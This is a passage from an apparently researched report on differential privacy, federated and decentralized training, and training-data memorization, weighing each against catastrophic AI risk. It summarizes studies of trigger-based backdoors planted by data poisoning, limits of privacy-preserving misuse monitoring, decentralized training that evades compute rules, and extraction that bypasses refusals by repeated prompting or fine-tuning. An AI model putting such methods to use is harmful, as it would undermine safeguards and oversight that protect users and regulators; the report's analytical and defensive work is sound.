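At ε = 2, the group guarantee for 250 records is a factor of e^500, a 218-digit number. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a factor this large sets no meaningful limit. VaultGemma's guarantee would be even weaker, because the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and would fill about 410 of its sequences. To give 250 records the protection that VaultGemma gives one, a developer would need an ε of 0.008, and the model would be much worse than even VaultGemma.

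Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, which is more dangerous than producing gibberish. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Such a backdoor in a widely used model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that makes a model a safe assistant, and in some of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors.

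### Whether noise and clipping blunt poisoning anyway

Private training could resist poisoning even when its formal guarantee is too weak to rule out a successful attack. Clipping limits how far any example can push the model, and noise may drown out the influence that remains.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) found signs of this. It proved that an attacker who changes k records can reduce a suitable measure of distance from the attack's goal by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 2, that bound allows a tenfold reduction with two records. In experiments on simple models, the attacks needed more records than the theorem's minimum, but they worked once the attacker could poison enough.

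In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, so clipping removes much of their extra influence. In their tests on small models, DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly mislabeled data. It also defeated an attack that used a single poisoned example, and attackers who used several had to add more. DP-SGD worked even with too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. One strong attack still succeeded, though Hong and colleagues considered it unrealistic.

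Oprea and Jagielski disagreed that privacy was responsible for the protection. They trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using a private method that adds noise without clipping gradients, and attacked them with five mislabeled copies of a target image. The private classifiers were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and stronger privacy made them more so. At ε = 2, the typical attack did about nine times as much damage as it did to a classifier with no defense. Clipping without noise did better, beating ordinary training in roughly half of cases. They concluded that any protection comes from clipping, and that the noise mostly harms the model on the unusual examples that are easiest to attack.

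Noise mattered more in experiments on language models. In the fine-tuning tests at ε = 5, clipping alone only sometimes stopped models from learning repeated text, while clipping and noise together always did. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and found that at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. A model that cannot learn a fact from 900 repetitions might not learn a backdoor from 250 documents either. But VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2 because its batches were so large. A low ε therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning repeated material.

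A rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings suggests that the noise might not hide 410 poisoned sequences. Each sequence appeared in training about four times, so one sequence could push the model in any given direction by at most four times the clipping limit. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction would typically add up to about 194 times the limit, which is easily enough to hide a single sequence. But if all 410 poisoned sequences pushed the same way, they could contribute nearly 1,700 times the limit. This is the attacker's best case, because real gradients would not align perfectly and clean examples might counteract them.

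*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) provides some direct evidence against the defense. It describes an attack on federated learning in which the central server plants the backdoor. Adding as much noise as the training could tolerate made the attack less precise but did not remove the backdoor. But that was too little noise for a serious privacy guarantee, and a dishonest server has more power than someone who posts documents on the web.

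Other researchers have tried to replace the empty guarantee with a useful one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses more exact accounting than the group formula to prove that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular prediction. The proofs cover small image classifiers and require training many copies of the model, which is feasible for a model that classifies handwritten digits but not for a large language model.

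None of these experiments settles whether private training protects language models trained on web text against poisoning. A direct test would repeat the work of Souly and colleagues using DP-SGD. At full scale this would take a lot of computation, since VaultGemma took roughly 15 times as much as their largest model, but a first test could use a smaller private model. Until someone runs it, poisoning is a reason to study clipping and noise as defenses, but it is weak grounds for counting differential privacy grants in general as safety work.

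### Studying how people use AI without reading their conversations

Differential privacy can also protect people while a company studies how they use a finished model. This use is more clearly connected to catastrophic risk, because a company that knows how people misuse its model can respond. Anthropic built Clio, the best-known system for such studies, without differential privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that produces detailed written descriptions.

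Clio uses language models to summarize each conversation, leaving out private details. It groups similar conversations and writes a title and description for each group. It then discards groups with too few conversations or too few users, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

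Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94 percent of them in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is good at finding patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. A single request for such text looks like ordinary marketing, so the abuse becomes visible only across thousands of similar requests. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected kinds of misuse when it launched new features, and to find where its automatic filters were blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones.

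*Urania* (2025) describes a later system that summarizes conversations under a formal differential privacy guarantee. Its summaries are still somewhat worse than those of a system without the guarantee. The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so by the group formula, the privacy budget for someone who has had 30 conversations is 30 times as large.

Both approaches are likely to miss a lone user with a catastrophic aim. If one person's request for help making a pathogen resembles no one else's, Clio will discard the request's group as too small. Differential privacy comes close to mathematically requiring that the system miss that person. Suppose a private system at ε = 2 raises a particular alarm by mistake in 1 report out of 1,000. A single dangerous conversation can raise the chance of that alarm to at most about 7.4 in 1,000, so the system would miss it more than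 99 percent of the time. A user with many such conversations would be easier to detect, but a guarantee that covered whole users, which *Urania* leaves to future work, would hide that user too.

Coverage is also limited. Tamkin and colleagues' published results leave out business customers and everyone who reaches the model through their own software. No company can use such a system to monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

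To catch a lone attacker, a company needs filters that examine each conversation and can act on it. Aggregate monitoring can't replace these filters, but it can help engineers improve them, for example by revealing a kind of request the filters often miss.

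## Federated learning: training without pooling the data

Google researchers developed federated learning to train a shared model on phone users' data without collecting it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard method, federated averaging. The researchers wanted to improve features such as next-word prediction by training on what people type, which differs from public text such as Wikipedia but includes passwords and private messages.

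### One round of federated averaging

The server and the participants repeat four steps until the model is good enough:

1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current weights.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data, often for many steps.
3. Each participant sends back an update, meaning the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each participant in proportion to its number of records, and adds the result to the current weights.

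Suppose three hospitals take part, with 100, 300 and 600 records. One of the model's weights stands at 1.50, and after local training the hospitals report changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The server computes

(100/1,000 × 0.2) + (300/1,000 × 0.1) + (600/1,000 × 0.4) = 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.29

and the weight becomes 1.79. A simple average would have been 0.23, because it would have given the smallest hospital as much influence as the largest. The server does the same sum for every other weight.

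If each hospital took a single training step using all its records, the average would be exactly the step that a computer would take on the pooled data. But sending updates is slower than computing locally, so hospitals usually take many steps between exchanges. Each hospital's copy of the model then drifts toward its own patients, and averaging the copies only approximates training on the pooled data.

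The approximation works because everyone starts each round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was much worse than either model if the two had started from different random weights, but better than both if they had started from the same weights. In their experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than exchanging updates after every step.

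### What updates reveal, and how to hide them

An update never contains more information than the data it was computed from, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But it can still reveal a lot about that data. They give the example of a simple language model with a separate weight for each word. Training on a message changes only the weights for words in that message, so the server can see which words the user typed.

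Numbers can leak in a similar way. Suppose a hospital takes one training step on one patient's data, using a model that multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight and then adds a constant. The gradient for the constant is a number g that depends on the model's error. The gradient for the weight on the patient's age is g times the age. If the server receives 2 and 142, it can divide 142 by 2 to learn that the patient is 71. With 600 patients, the same division gives only a blend of their ages. Larger groups and more complicated models make the attack harder, but McMahan and colleagues warned that it remains possible. TRUMPET, the EU project for cancer hospitals, planned to test its defenses by having outside experts try to identify patients, according to CORDIS.

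Secure aggregation, a form of multi-party computation, gives the server the total of the updates without revealing any individual update. In the example, each hospital first multiplies its update by its number of records, which gives 20, 30 and 240. Each pair of hospitals then agrees on a secret random number, and one hospital adds the number to its contribution while the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B choose 57, A and C choose 812, and B and C choose 345.

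| Hospital | True contribution | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +57 + 812 | 889 |
| B | 30 | −57 + 345 | 318 |
| C | 240 | −812 − 345 | −917 |
| Total | 290 | 0 | 290 |

The server divides 290 by 1,000 and gets 0.29 as before. Real systems draw the random numbers from a range so large that a masked contribution reveals nothing. They also need a way to recover the missing random numbers if a hospital loses its connection partway, because its masks would no longer cancel.

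The total still reveals some information. If A and B share their contributions with each other, they can subtract both from the total and learn C's exactly. Hospitals can add differential privacy to limit this leak and how much of its training data the finished model reproduces.

Secure aggregation also stops the server from checking individual updates for tampering. Suppose hospital A, or someone who has broken into its computers, submits 520 instead of 20. That is an update of 5.2, 26 times the honest value, and the server would probably reject it if it could read it. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 790, and raises the weight by 0.79, which may look plausible. Requiring each hospital to prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit would partly fix this, but a harmful update of ordinary size would still get through.

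### What an ordinary grant does for catastrophic risk

A typical grant for federated learning has no visible bearing on catastrophic risk. If ten hospitals jointly train a model to find tumors, their work may save lives, which is the reason to fund it, but it does not remove dangerous knowledge from any model, help outsiders test a secret one or limit anyone's misuse of AI. It also does not make powerful general-purpose AI easier to build or harder to monitor.

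Research on tampering is a little more relevant to catastrophic risk. TRUMPET's description includes insiders who stop a shared model from learning or steer it toward a false solution, and a defense against them might also be useful for larger models. But a funder who wanted to protect large models from sabotage would achieve more by funding research on that problem directly.

### From phones to distant data centers

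Federated averaging is also useful when privacy is not the goal. In ordinary training of a large language model, thousands of chips exchange gradients after every step, so companies put the chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted federated averaging to train one model on groups of chips with poor connections between them. The groups can be in different cities, and each trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text.

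DiLoCo makes two main changes to plain federated averaging. Each site trains with AdamW, the usual algorithm for language models, for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything. The system then applies momentum to the average update, carrying over some of the movement from earlier rounds. The momentum was important, because plain federated averaging performed poorly in the same tests.

For example, if a model has 10 billion weights at two bytes each, each site has to send 20 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 160 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sites that exchange after every step spend 16 times as long sending as computing. If they exchange every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 160, which adds about 3 percent to the computing time. Over those 500 steps, each site sends 20 gigabytes instead of 10,000.

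Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million weights and eight sites. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 while exchanging every 500 steps, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same computation and exchanged every step. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Their largest model had 400 million weights, so the experiment didn't show whether the method would work at a useful size.

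It has since worked on much larger models, though with some loss of efficiency. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training at eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the computation. By a naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

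Google has also adapted DiLoCo to cope with failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so a broken site does not stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips did useful work 40 percent of the time as a single group and 86 percent of the time when divided into 16 groups. The real experiments used thousands of chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. For a company with several data centers, this approach could make very large training runs easier to power and more reliable.

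### The largest models trained over the internet

Smaller organizations use related methods to pool chips that none of them could afford alone. The largest model they have finished appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants joined and left freely during training, provided they had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each ran 30 training steps between exchanges of updates, which it compressed by a factor of more than 146. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, says about 20 took part and thinks the result is typical of models from 2023 or 2024.

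The table compares Covenant-72B with other models trained over the internet and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The computation column shows each model's estimated training operations as a share of 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The estimates use a standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

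| Model | Weights | Tokens | Share of EU threshold | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6% | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3% | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5% | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.007% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B (data center) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8% | 65.6 |

Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B but is not a finished model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it a test of whether the system works, and the company behind it stopped training after about two days to save money. The system splits the model among participants, so each needs only one chip. It ran about 65 percent as fast as the same chips would have in one data center. Another company, 0G, says its training framework has scaled to 107 billion weights.

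Covenant-72B also shows why open participation and secure aggregation are hard to combine. Its organizers could not assume that strangers were honest, so a program called a validator scored their updates. It measured the model's error before and after applying each update, and it penalized participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text. These checks require access to individual updates. Participants posted theirs where all the others could download them, so this version of the method gives them no privacy, even though it descends from a privacy technique.

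### Rules that depend on large data centers

Training is easier to regulate when it happens in a few very large data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that such sites are easy to detect and belong to a small number of companies. If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, they would need to detect violations, and a training run spread across many ordinary sites would be harder to detect.

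Developers could avoid some rules more easily than others by spreading training across sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required cloud companies to report large clusters of chips with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Sites joined only by one-gigabit links would not have counted as a single cluster, however many chips they had in total. The EU's threshold is harder to avoid because it counts operations wherever they take place, so a developer cannot legally escape it by spreading them out.

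Ansari points out that enforcement of the EU and US rules relied on companies' own figures, which nobody could check independently. Software can recognize AI training from a data center's power and network use. It was 95 percent accurate in tests where nobody tried to evade it, but it does worse when a training run is spread across several cloud companies. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can also split the work among others.

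For now, training runs over the internet are too small to matter much for catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. It suggests that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, judging by the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network.

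A training run over the internet could become a problem for regulators well before it reaches the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed only about 21 times as much computation to cross the EU's threshold, which is roughly one year's growth at the rate Epoch AI found. A network as powerful as the volunteer project at its peak could reach twice that threshold in 100 days. Whether such a model would be dangerous depends on what developers can do with that much computation, and they can do more as their methods improve.

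Large companies that divide training among their own sites have far more computing power, but they are easier to watch. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, called fears about decentralized training overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough chips to train a leading model, even across several locations, so a government could follow their purchases. Each site would still be large, and the cables between sites would require visible construction. Companies may not want to split their runs anyway. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects them to first build single sites that use several gigawatts.

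That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Many computers can generate attempts separately and exchange information less often than in ordinary training. A run called INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, and those generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. But its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the successor centrally, which suggests a data center is still the better choice for those who can get one. A group trying to hide might accept the inefficiency. Governments trying to catch it would need checks that do not depend on spotting a large building, such as technical proofs of how a model was trained.

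### Whether public grants made a difference

Even if decentralized training turns out to be dangerous, governments that fund federated learning may bear little responsibility for it, because the methods were developed largely inside Google, first for phones and then for data centers. The original federated averaging paper came entirely from Google, and DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo at larger sizes, thanks two of the inventors of federated averaging, Brendan McMahan and Daniel Ramage, for guidance and leadership support.

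A researcher's employer is imperfect evidence of who funded an idea, since company researchers build on academic work. Covenant-72B has nine authors, two of them from Mila, a Montreal research institute that receives public money. But McMahan and colleagues credit earlier researchers who averaged separately trained models inside data centers, for example for speech recognition. Engineers had a reason to develop low-communication training regardless of privacy, so they would probably have done so without privacy grants, though perhaps somewhat later.

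Some future grants could do more to advance decentralized training. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a system tested on models of up to 1 billion weights and says that reaching 70 billion or more will require new strategies. The remaining problems include coping with participants who come and go and rewarding them enough to stay. A grant to solve these problems for large language models would help much more than a grant to connect cancer hospitals, though a database could list both under "federated learning".

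### Opening up data that was out of reach

Federated learning can also make AI more capable by giving developers more training data. McMahan and colleagues considered it most useful where private data are better for training than any public substitute. Phones also supply the correct answers without separate labelling, since a typed message shows which word came next.

Companies' private code, correspondence and records of how skilled people do their jobs could improve a general-purpose model. Several drug companies could train a shared model on their unpublished experiments, and the result might be better at designing both medicines and poisons. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, one advantage of the latest version of DiLoCo is that countries and organizations can contribute without sending sensitive data to a central facility.

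DiLoCo's early tests suggest that differences between participants' data would not be a serious obstacle. When Douillard and colleagues gave each of eight sites a different kind of text, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 when they divided the text at random. But the model was small and trained on public web pages. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B were also trained on public text, so they don't show how much private data would add.

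Technology may not be the main barrier. A drug company that contributes its unpublished results to a shared model gives its competitors some of the benefit, even if they never see the records. Patients and regulators may also object to uses that keep the data private. A program is therefore more likely to open up new data if it negotiates the agreements as well as paying for the software. During those negotiations, funders can decide whether the data may go into a general-purpose model or only a narrow one.

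## Memorization and the extraction of training data

A model trained on hospital records can memorize them even if each hospital keeps its records on its own computers. A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example closely enough that someone could reproduce it or detect that it was in the training data. Researchers mostly study memorization to protect privacy or settle copyright disputes, but some of their findings also affect how well anyone can evaluate a dangerous model.

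### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use the example of a training set that contains the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Someone who performs membership inference already has the whole sentence and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. They can test this by checking whether the model assigns this number a much higher probability than other nine-digit numbers. Someone who attempts extraction has only the words "Alice's ID is" and tries to get the model to output the number. Memorization makes both attacks possible, and it is a property of the weights whether or not anyone attacks the model.

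The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that extraction is the more serious leak because the attacker does not need to know the secret in advance. Extraction also shows that a passage was in the training data, since a model cannot plausibly produce a long and unusual passage almost word for word by coincidence. But failing to extract a passage does not show that it was absent, because models train on a great deal of text that nobody can extract.

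A model may also memorize most of a record but get one part wrong, for example by producing 123 456 correctly and then a wrong 666. Chen and Shokri found that about 90 percent of the training sequences they tested were not memorized exactly, though some of these were barely memorized at all. They tried to correct the errors by comparing the model with a smaller one, which helps to show which words the larger model learned from a particular text. On the open Pythia models, this recovered 5 to 9 percent of ten-token continuations with one error and less than 1 percent of those with two.

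### Measuring extraction

The standard test for memorization starts with 100 tokens of text known to be in the model's training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and compares its continuation with the next 50. Extraction succeeds only if every token matches. The extraction rate is the share of samples for which this happens.

A yes-or-no result hides how likely the match was, since models choose their words partly at random. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a newer measure, the probability that the model will produce the exact continuation. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can multiply the probabilities of the correct ones:

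p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 percent chance, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Meta's LLaMA 1 30B had a 35 percent chance of exactly reproducing a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about "careless people", which requires an average of nearly 98 percent per token. Someone would need about three attempts to extract the sentence from that model and more than 62 from Microsoft's Phi 4.

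Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.01 percent chance of generating it, or about 83 percent per token. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what the threshold should be, since grammar alone makes some words easy to predict. The measure also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

### What researchers have extracted

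*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, introduced the attack. The researchers had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out passages to which it assigned unusually high probability, and checked whether they came from its training data. Their simplest method yielded nine confirmed passages, and better methods yielded many more. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. They also found a way to make ChatGPT depart from its usual chatbot style, which led it to produce training data 150 times as often.

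Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a particular book a particular model had memorized, whereas those earlier studies collected whatever text the models produced. They tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. The table shows the share of two books that they could extract from three of the models with a probability of at least 50 percent per passage, and the share with a probability of at least 1 percent.

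| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (50% / 1%) | *Sandman Slim* (50% / 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.3% / 90.9% | 0.1% / 0.4% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 4.4% / 25.5% | 0.1% / 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.1% / 0.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could regenerate nearly the whole book by giving the model the first line and then feeding its own output back to it. But even the largest models memorized little of most books, including *Sandman Slim*. Pythia trained on both books and memorized almost nothing of either, so a model cannot necessarily recite a book that was in its training data.

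Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for memorized text and often filter the output, while open-weight models have few defenses. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models from 2025 would reproduce text from 13 books. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and none of the models could continue it.

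| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many variations of it, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more from GPT-4.1 when they started again at each chapter, so its refusals had hidden some of what it had memorized. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the companies by these results. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, because most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less.

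In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to bypass refusals. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. They tested 81 books by 47 authors, with 100 attempts per passage. They counted a word as recovered if it belonged to a run of at least five words that matched the book, excluding phrases already in the summary.

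Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o recovered an average of 7 percent of each book and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models recovered an average of 49 percent of books by other authors. Five words is a low threshold for a match, and about three quarters of the recovered words came from runs of fewer than ten. Longer runs are better evidence of memorization. The longest exceeded 460 words, and GPT-4o recovered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50.

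The fine-tuning did not teach the models these books. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories hardly worked. Liu and colleagues argue that the models' original training almost certainly included Woolf's novels, and that fine-tuning on familiar text revived recall of other books from the same period of training.

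### Who paid for the extraction studies

Public grants supported some of this research, usually by paying individual researchers. The GPT-2 study acknowledges an NSF award that supported one author, Florian Tramèr. Ahmed Ahmed had an NSF graduate fellowship, a Knight-Hennessy fellowship and a grant from the Georgetown Foundation. Cooper and colleagues used Stanford's computers and name no public grant, and Cooper was then a full-time Microsoft employee. The ChatGPT study's first two authors worked at Google DeepMind, with collaborators at several universities. Chen and Shokri state that they had no specific grant from any public, commercial or nonprofit funder.

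This record offers little evidence that extraction research depends on public privacy programs. Companies have their own reasons to fund it, including copyright lawsuits. Public money helped train some of the people who do this research, and public funding can also come from a safety program, as with the Canadian grant to Mijung Park.

Extracting training data could be dangerous in itself if a developer had trained a model on secret weapons research. Extracting *Harry Potter* will not cause a catastrophe, and an attacker can find the original of any public text without using the model. Any larger effect on catastrophic risk has to come from what researchers can learn from memorization about tests, refusals and training data.

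### Memorized test questions

Developers rely partly on standard tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a 1,000-question test without memorization, but has memorized the answers to 200 questions chosen at random. It will get those 200 right along with 60 percent of the other 800, for a score of 68 percent.

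How much memorized test answers matter depends on what the test measures. On a test of dangerous knowledge, they make the model look more capable than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly, they can make it look safer than it is. That mistake is worse, because the developer may then release a model that misbehaves in situations the test did not cover.

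Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a set of models for studying contamination, privacy and copyright. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair trained on the web text alone. For the other, they inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each repeated a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. Because they assigned the repetitions at random, they could separate the effect of repetition from other factors, such as how easy a question was.

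Researchers found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once in 100 billion tokens is memorized more strongly than one that appears once in 500 billion. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. A single copy of a test in an enormous training set is therefore less of a problem than a popular test that many websites have copied.

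Membership inference seems well suited to detecting contamination, since the tester already has the questions. But Chen and Shokri note that researchers have found it hard to do on large language models. Wei and colleagues' models make it easier to compare methods fairly, because the researchers know which items each model trained on.

Testers would have discovered contamination without privacy research, because they already have reason to worry that answers have leaked and have simpler ways to check. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Flanigan, who found that models did better on tests released before their training data cutoff than on later ones. Testers can also write new questions and keep them secret. Privacy research helped to measure the problem more precisely, partly with public money. Wei and colleagues had an NSF grant and free computing from a US government program,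 as well as support from Nvidia and an Amazon-funded gift.

### Refusals that hide what a model remembers

Companies train models to refuse requests for dangerous information, such as how to culture a pathogen. A model that refuses may never have learned the information, or it may have learned it and then been trained not to give it. Liu and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities for books because Meta has released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after its training as an assistant.

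By their measure, the original model recovered up to 92 percent of a book. In the assistant version, recovery fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami's novels, which do not contain the text of the test books, raised recovery to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Most of the memorized text had therefore remained in the weights, although the assistant appeared to have lost it.

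If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a test that counts refusals will underestimate what someone could get from a model by fine-tuning it. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. These companies might screen customers' training data for harmful material, but Woolf's novels would pass any reasonable screen.

Memorized books are an imperfect comparison for dangerous knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that models recovered more of popular books than of obscure ones, and a dangerous protocol is likely to be more obscure than a popular book. Reciting a text is also different from being able to use it, since a model might recite a textbook and still give bad advice on a laboratory problem, or give competent advice without remembering a sentence of the book. The experiment shows that assistant training can leave knowledge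 in place, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous skill fine-tuning would restore.

Safety researchers had already reached the general conclusion without privacy research. Liu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it too. Books allow a cleaner measurement because a researcher can compare the output with the original word by word, whereas judging whether a model has recovered a dangerous skill requires experts and a good test. The same comparison can help to check whether a method for removing memorized material has worked.

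### Checking which data a model was trained on

A government might require developers to leave certain data out of training, such as detailed work on making viruses more contagious. Extraction gives outsiders a simple way to catch a developer that breaks this rule. If they can get the model to reproduce a long passage from a forbidden paper, the paper was almost certainly in the training data. But if they fail, they learn very little, because models cannot reproduce most of their training data.

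Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a more thorough check for an inspector who has the developer's cooperation. They wanted regulators to be able to verify what data went into a model, and rival countries to be able to verify each other's claims about military AI. Their method uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on, even if it could never recite them. It works as follows:

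1. Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. The fingerprint determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single character in the data would change the entire order.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It then gives these checkpoints to the inspector, together with the data and the code.
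3. The inspector recomputes the fingerprint and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
4. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the inspector samples about 1 percent of the examples. The memorization score of an example is the model's average error on text kept out of training, minus its error on that example. The score should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the example, and then slowly fade.
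5. If the scores look wrong, or the weights moved unusually far between two checkpoints, the inspector repeats that stretch of training and compares the result.

Suppose the model's average error on unseen text is 3.0. An example that the model has not yet trained on should have an error of about 3.0, which gives it a score of about zero. If its error falls to 2.8 at the next checkpoint while the average stays the same, its score rises to 0.2.

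An inspector can also use the scores to check whether a developer skipped some of the data it claims to have used. The inspector measures how much the scores of unseen examples changed between two checkpoints and notes the cutoff for the lowest tenth of those changes. If the developer used all the claimed examples, hardly any should fall below that cutoff. If it skipped half, that half would behave like unseen text, so about 5 percent of all the claimed examples would fall below. Dividing the observed share by 10 percent therefore gives an upper limit on the share it skipped. For example, if 0.5 percent fall below the cutoff, the developer skipped at most about 5 percent.

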